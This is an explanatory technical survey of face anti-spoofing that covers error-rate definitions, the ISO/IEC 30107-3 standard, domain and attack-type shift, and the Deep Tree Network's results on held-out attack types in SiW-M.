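# Face anti-spoofing against unseen attack types and adversarial perturbations

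## What face anti-spoofing does and how its errors are measured

Face anti-spoofing means deciding whether a face image comes from a live person present at the camera. Standards bodies call it presentation attack detection, and vendors often call it liveness detection. A face recogniser, the network that decides whose face it is, measures how closely an image resembles a stored one, so a good photograph of the right person can pass. Phones, payment apps and banks that open accounts remotely therefore need a second check. Early methods relied on hand-picked cues such as blinking, head movement or the texture of printed paper. The survey *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes how deep networks trained on live and fake faces came to dominate the field. Those networks do well on the kinds of fake in their training data but often fail on others.

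### One image on its way through the system

When a customer logs in to her bank with her face, the phone's camera records one or more frames. The anti-spoofing network turns them into a single spoof score, which the software compares with a threshold. If the score falls below the threshold, the image goes on to the recogniser, which checks whether the face matches the reference the bank stored at enrolment. In this serial arrangement, a rejected image never reaches the recogniser. Yu and colleagues also describe a parallel arrangement, in which both networks score every image and the system combines the two scores into one decision.

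Some systems require the customer to turn her head or blink. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, calls these checks active and distinguishes them from passive checks, which require no action from the user and analyse only what the camera captured.

An attacker can enter this chain in front of the camera, with a presentation attack, or behind it, with an injection attack. In a presentation attack, the camera works normally and records a fake or disguised face. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with false images or video, for instance through a virtual camera, which is a program that appears to the system as a physical camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names personal devices as a particular concern because software on them cannot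 readily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. The anti-spoofing network may still receive the injected image, but an injected recording has not been filmed a second time, so it lacks the paper grain and screen patterns that reveal prints and replays.

ISO/IEC treats the two routes separately. ISO/IEC (2023) limits its testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, to attacks at the capture device. Injection attacks have a separate project, 25456. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* gives a reason for the split: biometrics testers estimate how likely an attack is to work over many trials, while security testers check whether the attacker got in. The ballot text for the new project, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, leaves the testing of presentation attacks to the 30107 series. Rijo lists the project as under development as of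 September 2026.

### Attack families and the two aims

Researchers mostly study five families of presentation attack. In a print attack, the attacker holds up a photograph, which may be flat, bent around the face, or cut open at the eyes so the attacker can blink through the holes. A replay attack shows a photo or video on a phone, tablet or monitor. 3D masks range from paper and hard resin to soft silicone and latex. Make-up attacks change the look of the attacker's face. Partial attacks cover only one region of the face, for example with printed glasses. *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues, 2019) divides these families into 13 types, including five kinds of mask and three of make-up.

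Attackers use these instruments either to impersonate someone or to hide who they are. The literature calls the second aim obfuscation, evasion or concealment. In the serial arrangement, an impersonator has to pass as live in the first network and then match another person's reference in the second. Someone evading a casino's watchlist also has to pass as live, but then match nobody on the list. Ngan and colleagues tested detection of the two aims as separate functions, though they point out that every successful impersonation also hides the attacker's identity.

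In the standard, the opposite of an attack is a bona fide presentation, meaning one made in the way the system's policy intends. The usual shorthand is "live face", although a live person can also present an attack, for example by wearing a heavy disguise.

### The error rates

An anti-spoofing network can accept an attack or reject a live face. Suppose a test contains $P$ attacks with spoof scores $p_1,\dots,p_P$ and $N$ live faces with scores $b_1,\dots,b_N$, and that the system flags every image whose score reaches the threshold $T$. Let $H(x)$ equal 1 when $x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Ngan and colleagues, the two error rates are

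$$\text{APCER}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} H(p_i - T), \qquad \text{BPCER}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(b_i - T).$$

APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the network wrongly accepts as live, and it measures security. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of live faces that the network wrongly rejects, and it measures inconvenience. Some papers, including *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), score how live a face looks instead of how fake. This reverses the inequalities but doesn't change what the error rates mean.

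Three further figures compress the pair into one number:

$$\text{ACER}(T) = \text{HTER}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{APCER}(T) + \text{BPCER}(T)\right],$$

$$\text{EER} = \text{APCER}(T^*) = \text{BPCER}(T^*), \quad \text{where } T^* \text{ makes the two equal},$$

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(p > b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p = b), \quad \text{for a random attack } p \text{ and a random live face } b.$$

ACER stands for average classification error rate, HTER for half total error rate, EER for equal error rate and AUC for area under the curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of live faces rejected as the threshold changes, so computing AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

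A small example shows how much these numbers can differ. A laboratory tests a network on 200 live faces and 100 attacks at a fixed threshold. The network rejects 10 of the live faces, so its BPCER is 10/200, or 5%. Its results on the attacks are as follows.

| Attack type | Attacks | Accepted as live | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Replay | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Silicone mask | 20 | 8 | 40% |
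| All pooled | 100 | 12 | 12% |

With the pooled APCER, the average error is (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5%. With the APCER of the most successful attack type, it is (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5%. Both figures appear in the literature under the name ACER, even though they describe the same network in the same test. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of attacks, since a test with more masks and fewer prints would have raised it without any change to the network. The 40% is uncertain too, because eight successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61% at 95% confidence.

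Suppose the laboratory now lowers the threshold so that the network flags more images, and the network rejects 16 live faces and accepts 8 attacks. Both error rates are then 8%, so the EER is 8%. To compute the AUC, the laboratory pairs every attack with every live face, which makes 20,000 pairs. If the attack has the higher spoof score in 19,200 of them, the AUC is 0.96.

An average error of 50% is chance level, but a network that accepts everybody also gets 50%, with an APCER of 100% and a BPCER of zero. The average is therefore a poor guide to security on its own. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Das, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reports an iris competition in which the best entry had a BPCER of 0.46% and an APCER of 59.10%. Its average error was just under 30%, even though more than half of the attacks got through.

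Ngan and colleagues hold one error rate at 1% and report the other, instead of averaging the two. The APCER at a BPCER of 1% suits an automatic border gate, where most travellers are honest and long queues are disruptive. For access to a bank account, the BPCER at an APCER of 1% is more suitable. They also count every image that an algorithm fails to process as a flagged attack, so crashes on live faces raise its BPCER.

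Most academic papers instead set the threshold where the two error rates are equal on a separate development set, then apply it unchanged to the test data. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) is one example. When the test data come from a different camera, part of the error may come from a badly placed threshold rather than from the scores.

### What the current standard requires

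The current edition is the second, published in January 2023, according to ISO (2023). It defines APCER for a single "species" of attack instrument, meaning fakes made by the same method, and calls for evaluators to rate each species separately. It also defines a summary figure, the APCER of the most successful species within a given attack potential (a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation). Because APCER applies to a single species, the 12% in the example is not, strictly, an APCER.

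ISO/IEC justify this by comparing two systems facing ten species. One detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The other detects 85% of the attacks from each species. For a security analysis, the standard ranks the 90% system lower, since an attacker who learns of the tenth species gets in every time. If something else kept attackers from using that species, the ranking would reverse. Which system is better therefore depends on which attacks the attacker can use, and a pooled rate doesn't reflect that.

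Averaging over attack types can be reasonable because it rewards detection across all of them. Das and colleagues ranked competitors by an average for this reason, although they knew of the recommendation to report the worst type. They weighted each type by its number of samples. Textured contact lenses made up 4,336 of their 7,101 attack images, so lenses account for about 61% of the weight in the 59.10% average.

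ACER is the average of APCER and BPCER. Das and colleagues note that the 2017 edition had deprecated it for industry evaluations, and *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) reports it only for completeness and comparison with other work. The 2023 edition does not define such an average, and its list of main changes does not mention restoring one. The closest measure in that edition is a new one for complete systems, which adds the share of impostor attacks accepted to the share of genuine users refused.

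*LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* still present their ACER as following ISO/IEC 30107-3. The two rates that ACER averages do come from the standard, but the average itself was deprecated there in 2017. The calculation can also vary within a single paper. *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) computes ACER from the worst attack type when it tests within one dataset, but uses plain HTER, without that rule, when it tests across datasets. Comparing two average error rates therefore requires checking which attacks went into each.

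The standard warns that a test on one set of attack instruments does not predict the error on another set, and that a second laboratory with more skilled testers may get a higher APCER from the same material. An APCER above zero proves only that the attack can work.

### Three ways for an input to be new

A network's input may come from an unfamiliar domain, show an unfamiliar attack type, or have been optimised to fool the network. Papers often use "generalisation" for handling any of these, although a network that handles one may not handle the others.

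A domain is the set of conditions under which images were taken, such as camera, lighting and location. In practice, researchers treat each dataset as one domain. They usually test on the MCIO benchmark, also written MICO or OCIM, which combines four older datasets. The counts below come from Yu and colleagues.

| Letter | Dataset | People | Live / attack videos | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | MSU-MFSD | 35 | 70 / 210 | Flat prints; tablet and phone replays |
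| C | CASIA-FASD | 50 | 150 / 450 | Flat, bent and cut prints; tablet replays |
| I | Idiap Replay-Attack | 50 | 200 / 1,000 | Flat prints; tablet and phone replays |
| O | OULU-NPU | 55 | 720 / 2,880 | Flat prints; replays |

Liu and colleagues give a larger total for OULU-NPU of 5,940 videos. Researchers usually train on three datasets and test on the fourth, so "OCI→M" means training on O, C and I and testing on M. The newest of the four dates from 2017, and none contains a mask, make-up or a partial covering. A low HTER on MCIO is therefore evidence that a method works with new cameras and rooms, but only against prints and replays.

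To test a detector on an unseen attack type, researchers leave that type out of training. They often use SiW-M, the database of 13 attack types that Liu and colleagues collected. Some experiments also change the domain. Yu and colleagues describe one that uses prints and replays from two datasets for training and 3D masks from two others for testing.

In a footnote, Liu and colleagues distinguish "unseen" attacks, which designers know about and can prepare for but which are missing from their training data, from "unknown" attacks, which are missing from the data and which designers don't know about. They then call both unknown. The distinction still matters for interpreting results, because every held-out type in a public database is merely unseen to anyone designing a network today. A designer who expects masks can choose features that suit them. Experiments with held-out types therefore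 probably overestimate somewhat how well a method would handle attacks nobody has thought of.

"Zero-shot" has two meanings in face anti-spoofing. For Liu and colleagues, it means detecting attack types absent from training, using a network trained on live faces and other attacks. In newer work such as *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, it means zero-shot prompting, in which a general vision-language model with no anti-spoofing training takes an image and a written question and gives a verdict. The attack may be an ordinary one, and the model's general training may well have included photographs of printed faces and phone screens. Error rates from the two kinds of test therefore measure different things.

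An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network err. A semantic perturbation is a change to a meaningful property of a face, such as hair, glasses or expression, chosen for the same purpose. The four test protocols that Yu and colleagues review vary only the dataset and the attack type, so they do not cover inputs optimised in either way. APCER is an error frequency over a collection of attacks that somebody assembled without using the network. An attacker who optimises uses the network or a copy of it to search for an input that it gets wrong, so a low APCER on ordinary attacks sets no limit on how often such a search succeeds. Exact pixel values reach the network only by injection, because printing and re-photographing an image alters them, but an attacker can wear glasses in front of the camera.

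## Why training on known attacks does not prepare a network for new ones

Most anti-spoofing networks are binary classifiers. Developers collect training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, label each one live ($y_i = 0$) or fake ($y_i = 1$), and adjust the network $f$ to make its average loss small:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is low when the score agrees with the label. Every term in the sum comes from a training image, so training rewards any property that separates the two groups in that particular collection. It hardly constrains the score of an image that resembles none of them. The network still produces a score for such an image, but that score may depend on accidents such as the network's starting weights.

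The problem is worse in face anti-spoofing than in many other binary classification tasks. Yu and colleagues compare it with classifying faces by gender, where hair, clothing and face shape offer obvious clues. Live and fake faces differ in material and geometry, which leaves traces so fine that people also struggle to see them.

### A closed class and an open one

*Learning Generalized Spoof Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (Feng, Hong et al., 2020) treats live faces as a closed set and fakes as an open one. Every live image is made the same way: light falls on the skin of a three-dimensional head, and a camera records it once. Fakes share only the fact that part of this process is missing or altered. Training on printed photos therefore teaches a network little about latex masks, even though training on live faces helps it recognize new live faces.

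The list of fakes also keeps growing. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, collected 51,281 samples of a new kind of mask, made of nylon. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, reflected a displayed face off a pane of glass in front of the camera, although they used faces on a laptop screen in place of living people.

Feng and colleagues present the closed set as an assumption. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, rely on a similar premise, that live faces vary relatively little between domains. Make-up weakens this premise, because everyday cosmetics and a make-up attack can put the same substances on the same skin. The system's policy then determines which of the two counts as live, and there may be no physical property of the image that distinguishes them.

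### A worked example with two features

Suppose a detector scores a face from 0 to 1 on two properties. The first is fine surface texture, which is moderate for skin with visible pores and high for paper grain or a screen pattern. The second is flatness. A real nose is closer to the camera than the cheeks, while all points on a sheet of paper are at about the same depth (Liu, Jourabloo and Liu, 2018, *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing*). The values below are invented, and each row stands for all images of its kind.

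| Presentation | Texture | Flatness | Sum | Distance from typical live face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face, good camera | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Print | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.94 |
| Replay | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Silicone mask | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Live face, poor camera | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The developers train on the first three rows. A classifier that adds the two features and flags any sum of 1 or more makes no training errors. The silicone mask has neither paper grain nor a flat surface, so its sum is only 0.20 and the classifier accepts it. The typical live face has a higher sum, 0.40, so a threshold low enough to catch the mask would also reject the typical customer.

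Other rules fit the same training data equally well. One flags a face when its flatness minus half its texture exceeds 0.05. The live face scores −0.05, the print 0.50 and the replay 0.45, so this rule also makes no training errors. It also catches the mask, which scores 0.125, but the first three rows give no reason to prefer it to the sum.

A different kind of detector models only live faces and flags whatever lies far from them. With a limit of 0.15 on the distance in the last column, it catches the print, the replay and the mask. It also rejects the customer with the poor camera, because blur hides her pores and makes her skin look as smooth as silicone. Raising the limit enough to admit her also admits the mask, which lies slightly closer to the typical live face than she does. Adding images from poor cameras to the training data would not help this detector either, because the live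 region would grow to include the mask. The detector would need a third feature that differs between silicone and blurred skin.

### Shortcuts

The texture and flatness in the example were at least related to whether the face was fake. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that matches the label in the training data but may not match it elsewhere. Liu, Jourabloo and Liu give the example of a tablet's bezel. If the bezel is visible in every replay used for training, a network can learn to detect bezels, and it fails when an attacker holds the tablet close enough to the camera that the bezel is out of view.

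The way researchers assemble a dataset can create such cues. CelebA-Spoof contains 625,537 images of 10,177 people. Its makers took all the live images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and recorded the fakes themselves, so any consistent difference in compression, framing or camera between the two sources would match the label. *CelebA-Spoof Challenge 2020 on Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021), the report on a contest that used the dataset, suggests using more realistic live images in future contests.

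Camera cues are particularly hard to remove. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Camera Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Face Anti-spoofing*, compared print attacks of the same person captured with a low-quality and a high-quality camera, and found that they produced very different patterns inside the network. Sensors and image processing leave traces mostly in the high frequencies, which carry the finest detail of an image. Paper texture and moiré, the wavy interference pattern that appears when a camera films a screen, are also found there, so filtering out fine detail to remove the camera's traces also removes much of the evidence of an attack. Cao and Ma (2025), in *Towards Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing from a Frequency Shortcut View*, add that networks tend to rely on whichever frequency bands are easiest to learn and neglect the rest.

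*Face Presentation Attack Detection by Excavating Causal Clues and Adapting Embedding Statistics* (Fang and Damer, 2023) treats information about the class (live or fake) as causal, identity and surroundings as non-causal, and the camera as a spurious factor. To imitate new conditions, Fang and Damer tested a standard technique that blends the feature statistics of different training images. When it mixed images at random, the HTER on one test, with CASIA-FASD as the unseen dataset, rose from 14.67% to 19.00%. They argue that the traces of an attack are part of an image's style, so mixing live and fake images blurs the distinction the network has to learn. Blending only images of the same class worked better.

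Background cues can help a network on datasets it was not trained on, contrary to the simplest version of the shortcut argument. In *Myope Models*, Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso (2021) trained networks on ROSE-Youtu, a dataset of prints, replays and paper masks, once with tightly cropped faces and once with the background left in, and tested them on two other datasets. Keeping the background lowered the plain binary classifier's equal error rate (EER) from 22.04% to 13.45% on NUAA, a dataset of prints, and from 29.43% to 12.29% on Replay-Attack. The EER should have risen if the background cues were peculiar to ROSE-Youtu. A heat map of one decision on a print highlighted the pin that held up the photograph.

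This is probably because different laboratories present their fakes in similar ways, with visible edges, supports and reflections. Such cues can appear in more than one dataset and still be easy for an attacker to remove, for example by hiding the pin. Better results on a second dataset therefore don't prove that a network has stopped using shortcuts.

### New conditions and new attacks

Machine-learning theory distinguishes two ways in which test data can differ from training data. Let $X$ be the image and $Y$ its label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift by

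$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X).$$

In covariate shift, the images change, but a given image still has the same probability of being fake. In semantic shift, the relationship between images and labels changes, typically because new categories appear. For example, a system that recognises objects on the street faces covariate shift when night falls, and semantic shift when bicycles appear that were not in its training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent.

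Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures of anti-spoofing networks to both. Known attacks filmed with a new camera are a covariate shift, and a new attack type is a semantic shift. The labels "live" and "fake" stay the same in either case, so the new category is hidden inside the fake class. One can write that class as a mixture,

$$P(x \mid \text{fake}) = \sum_a \pi_a \, P(x \mid a, c),$$

where $a$ runs over attack types, $\pi_a$ is the share of attacks of type $a$, and $c$ stands for the recording conditions. Covariate shift changes $c$. Semantic shift gives a positive share to a type whose share in training was zero. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) points out that the evidence also varies within a single type, and may cover the whole face or only part of it, so the boundaries between types are themselves somewhat arbitrary.

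To handle new conditions, a method has to ignore image changes caused by the camera or lighting. Methods that align features from several domains are designed to do this. Handling new attacks requires reacting to evidence that was absent from training, which is why some researchers model only live faces or simulate unknown attacks. These requirements can conflict. In the worked example, a loss of skin detail should not change the score when a poor camera causes it, but should raise the score when silicone does.

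*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found the general form of this conflict in experiments on detectors of unknown categories. The detectors relied so heavily on covariate shift that they easily mistook familiar categories under new conditions for unknown ones, which is the same error as rejecting the customer with the poor camera.

A new camera may change $P(Y \mid X)$ as well as $P(X)$, in which case the shift is not purely a covariate shift. Suppose the training data include silicone masks, and all the images were taken with good cameras. A very smooth face is then almost certainly a mask. Once customers with poor cameras join the system, the same smooth image may well show a live person, even though no new attack has appeared.

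### What the standard error bound promises

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit on how much worse a classifier can do in a new domain. Let $S$ be the source domain, where the training data come from, and $T$ the target domain, where the classifier has to work. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

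$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the classifier's error rates in the target and the source.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ estimates the divergence between the two domains. Take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.
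- The square root allows for estimating the divergence from samples. Here $m'$ is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class $\mathcal{H}$ is.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

The bound holds in the worked example but is no help in advance. Let the source be half live faces and half prints and replays, and the target half live faces and half silicone masks, all filmed with good cameras. The classifier that adds the two features has a source error of 0 and a target error of 50%. A classifier that accepts everybody disagrees with it on half of the source images and none of the target images, so half the divergence is at least 0.5. The bound therefore allows for the 50% target error, but a developer needs images of the new attack to estimate the divergence,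 and so cannot compute the bound before anyone has photographed that attack.

The term $\lambda$ also depends on target labels. In the example it can be zero, because the rule based on flatness minus half the texture classifies both domains without error. However, the source data alone are not enough to identify that rule.

The sampling term loosens the bound even when target images are available. For straight-line rules in two features ($d = 3$), with 10,000 images from each domain and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.32. A deep network is far more flexible, which pushes the term above 1 and makes the bound uninformative, since an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also limits only the average error over the target, which, like a pooled APCER, can stay low even if one rare attack type always succeeds.

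A better algorithm would not necessarily escape these limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm without labelled target data is guaranteed to succeed under either of two popular combinations of assumptions: covariate shift plus a small divergence, or covariate shift plus a small $\lambda$.

One of their examples places points along a line at small, equal intervals. Every second point belongs to the source and is labelled 0, and the points in between belong to the target and are labelled 1. The divergence between source and target is tiny, and covariate shift holds because no point has two labels. Yet a learner that has seen only the label 0 predicts 0 everywhere and gets the whole target wrong. It fails even though it also receives unlabelled target data, which a developer facing an unknown attack does not have.

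These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but real masks and cameras need not behave like the points on that line, so how often a particular network accepts a particular mask has to be measured. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves further impossibility theorems for detecting unknown classes, but notes that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker kind of guarantee.

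### Traces that fakes share

Many researchers reject the assumption made so far, that fakes have nothing in common. Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *Attack-Agnostic Deep Face Anti-Spoofing*, list colour distortion, bright reflections and moiré as differences that spoofing materials introduce. *Learning Multiple Explainable and Generalizable Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (2022) adds depth and the visible boundary of the paper or screen. Feng and colleagues describe fakes as an open set, but they also tie the evidence of an attack to the physical medium used. If every medium leaves some trace, a network that learned the right traces could detect attacks it had never seen.

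The argument works better for some attack families than for others.

| Attack | Printing or second filming | Wrong geometry | Artificial surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or replay | Yes | Yes, flat or bent | Yes, paper or screen |
| Paper mask | Yes, if printed | Partly | Yes |
| Hard resin mask | Not necessarily | Slightly, and rigid | Yes |
| Silicone mask | No | Hardly | Yes, but close to skin |
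| Make-up | No | No | Only the cosmetics |
| Injected recording of a live face | No | No | No |

Training on some paper and screen attacks can prepare a network for others. Neto and colleagues trained on six of the seven attack types in ROSE-Youtu and tested on the seventh, holding out each type in turn and leaving the background visible. Their best network had an equal error rate below 4% for six of the types and 7.57% for replays on a high-resolution Mac screen. However, all seven types use paper or screens, and the same cameras recorded the training and test data.

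Masks are harder to detect because, as Liu, Tan and colleagues note, their realistic colour, texture and shape can defeat detectors that rely on coarse texture or depth. Silicone differs from skin, but the difference helps a detector only if the image captures it. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) describes the remaining cues as minute variations in colour, texture and structure, which are sensitive to the recording environment, equipment and lighting.

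Another option is to detect a sign of life instead of a trace of the medium. Blood flow slightly changes the colour of facial skin with each heartbeat, and Liu, Jourabloo and Liu trained their network to estimate this signal from video. A pulse could serve as the missing third feature in the worked example, because a mask covers the skin. It is less reliable against replays, since a video of a living person may preserve the pulse. Head movement and changing light also disturb the measurement.

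## Experiments that hold out one attack type

Early experiments with held-out attack types covered only prints and replays. In 2019, Liu and colleagues extended the test to the 13 types in their database SiW-M (Spoof in the Wild with Multiple Attack Types). It holds 968 attack videos and 660 live videos of 493 people. Each video lasts five to seven seconds. Besides prints and replays, the attacks include five kinds of mask (half, silicone, transparent, paper and a mannequin head), three kinds of make-up and three partial coverings (paper glasses, "funny-eye" glasses and a piece of paper over part of the face).

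In each of 13 experiments, the network trains on 12 attack types and 80% of the live videos. The test uses the remaining attack type and the other 20% of the live videos, which show people who aren't in the live training videos. Developers can't use examples of an unknown attack to choose a threshold, so Liu and colleagues used the training data to set a threshold of 0.2 for all 13 tests. They counted every video frame as a separate test sample.

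Liu and colleagues deliberately made some of the material difficult. For prints and replays, they ran an existing detector while filming and recorded the attacks that it accepted as live. In one of the live sessions, they instead looked for genuine faces that it rejected. The detector was the 2018 network by Liu, Jourabloo and Liu that estimates depth and pulse, and the same method later served as the baseline. Although Liu and colleagues retrained it for the comparison, selecting attacks that it had missed may still have put it at a disadvantage on prints and replays.

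### The Deep Tree Network

Liu and colleagues designed the Deep Tree Network on the assumption that attack types share some traces and differ in others. The network sorts fakes into groups without labels for their types, and each group has its own classifier. A fake of a new type goes to the group it most resembles.

The tree has seven routing nodes and eight leaves, so every image passes three nodes on its way to a leaf. Convolutional layers turn the image into a feature vector $x$, and each node then computes

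$$\varphi(x) = (x-\mu)^{T} v, \qquad \lVert v \rVert = 1,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean feature vector at that node and $v$ is a direction learned in training. Images with a negative value go left and the others go right.

The direction $v$ should be the first principal component of the fakes at the node, which is the direction along which they vary most. Suppose four fakes reach a node, with invented values for blur and colour cast of (4, 1), (3, 1), (−3, −1) and (−4, −1). Their mean is zero, and they vary most along $v \approx (0.96, 0.27)$. The node sends the first two, which score about 4.1 and 3.2, to the right and the other two to the left. A new type of fake with features (2, 0) scores 1.9, so it goes right with the blurred fakes.

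Two losses train this routing. If $\bar X$ contains the centred feature vectors of the fakes at a node, one per row, the routing loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{route}} = \exp\!\left(-\alpha\, v^{T}\bar X^{T}\bar X v\right) + \beta\, \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\bar X^{T}\bar X\right).$$

The first term falls as the spread along $v$ grows. The second penalises spread in all directions together, because otherwise the network could lower the loss simply by making every feature larger. The uniqueness loss is

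$$\mathcal L_{\text{uniq}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\in S}\left(\bar x_k^{T}v\right)^2 + \frac{1}{N^-}\sum_{k\in S^-}\left(\bar x_k^{T}v\right)^2,$$

where $S$ contains the $N$ fakes that reach the node, and $S^-$ contains the $N^-$ other images: all the live faces and the fakes that went elsewhere. It makes a node respond strongly to its own fakes and weakly to everything else. Live faces therefore spread over many leaves, which gives each leaf genuine faces to compare with its group of fakes.

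Each leaf classifies the image as live or fake and predicts a 32 × 32 mask of where the spoofing material covers the face. The correct mask marks only the region around the eyes for paper glasses and is empty for a live face. The final spoof score is the average of the classifier's output and the strength of the predicted mask.

Liu and colleagues tested the routing with funny-eye glasses as the held-out type. The full network had an ACER of 19.3%. Sending each test image to a random leaf raised it to 26.6%, and sending all images to the same leaf raised it to 34.7%, averaged over the eight leaves. The EER also rose, from 19.8% to about 24% in both cases, so the benefit of routing did not depend on the choice of threshold. Removing the uniqueness loss raised the ACER to 41.3%, because the groups became too unequal for their classifiers to train properly.

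### Results by attack type

Averaged over the 13 experiments, the Deep Tree Network had an ACER of 16.8%, compared with 23.6% for the baseline. Most of this improvement seems to come from a better-fitting threshold. The mean EERs were 16.1% and 17.0%, so with the best threshold for each attack, the two networks would have performed almost equally well. At the fixed threshold of 0.2, the Deep Tree Network accepted fewer attacks (17.1% against 38.3%) but rejected more live faces (16.6% against 8.9%). Liu and colleagues argue that ACER is the more relevant figure because nobody can tune a threshold to an unknown attack. That is true of a deployed system, but the same threshold may not suit both networks equally well.

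*Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, 2021), the dissertation of the Deep Tree Network's first author, also reports the baseline method's results when all 13 attack types are in the training data. The table shows these results beside the held-out ones, all as percentages.

| Attack type | Baseline ACER, type in training | Baseline ACER, type held out | Deep Tree ACER, held out | Deep Tree APCER, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
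| Replay | 5.1 | 16.8 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| Print | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Half mask | 5.0 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 0.7 |
| Silicone mask | 10.2 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 24.5 |
| Transparent mask | 5.0 | 52.1 | 36.0 | 58.6 |
| Paper mask | 9.8 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Mannequin | 6.3 | 12.8 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Obfuscation make-up | 19.6 | 55.8 | 48.1 | 73.2 |
| Impersonation make-up | 5.0 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Cosmetic make-up | 26.5 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
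| Funny-eye glasses | 5.5 | 49.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Paper glasses | 5.2 | 40.5 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Partial paper | 5.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean over types | 8.7 | 23.6 | 16.8 | 17.1 |

The Deep Tree Network accepted as genuine 73.2% of the frames with obfuscation make-up, which hides the wearer's identity, and 58.6% of those with transparent masks. Both attack types leave much of the attacker's own face visible, and the network sorted about half of the transparent-mask images into the same leaf as the obfuscation make-up. Its mean APCER over the other attack types was 8.2%.

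Transparent masks and obfuscation make-up are difficult in different ways. When transparent masks were added to the training data, the baseline's ACER on them fell from 52.1% to 5.0%. The images therefore contain evidence of the attack, but a network trained only on the other 12 types does not learn to use it. Obfuscation make-up was still difficult when it was included in training, with an ACER of 19.6%. When it was held out, the Deep Tree Network's EER was 50.2%, which is chance level, so changing the decision threshold would not have helped.

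For cosmetic make-up, the error is instead higher when the type was in the training data. Extra examples alone should not raise the error. The two sets of experiments also differ in their thresholds and in how they divide the data, so small differences between the first two columns mean little.

### Modelling live faces alone

One-class detection models only live faces. It needs no attack images, so in theory all attack types are equally unfamiliar to it. Its results have depended heavily on the features used to describe a face.

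The main comparison uses SiW-Mv2, the second version of the SiW-M dataset. The makers of SiW-M withdrew the original for a possible revision, and *Multi-domain Learning for Updating Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2022) introduced SiW-Mv2 with 14 attack types, including separate coverings for the eyes and the mouth. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) reports 915 attack videos and 785 live videos in SiW-Mv2. Results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

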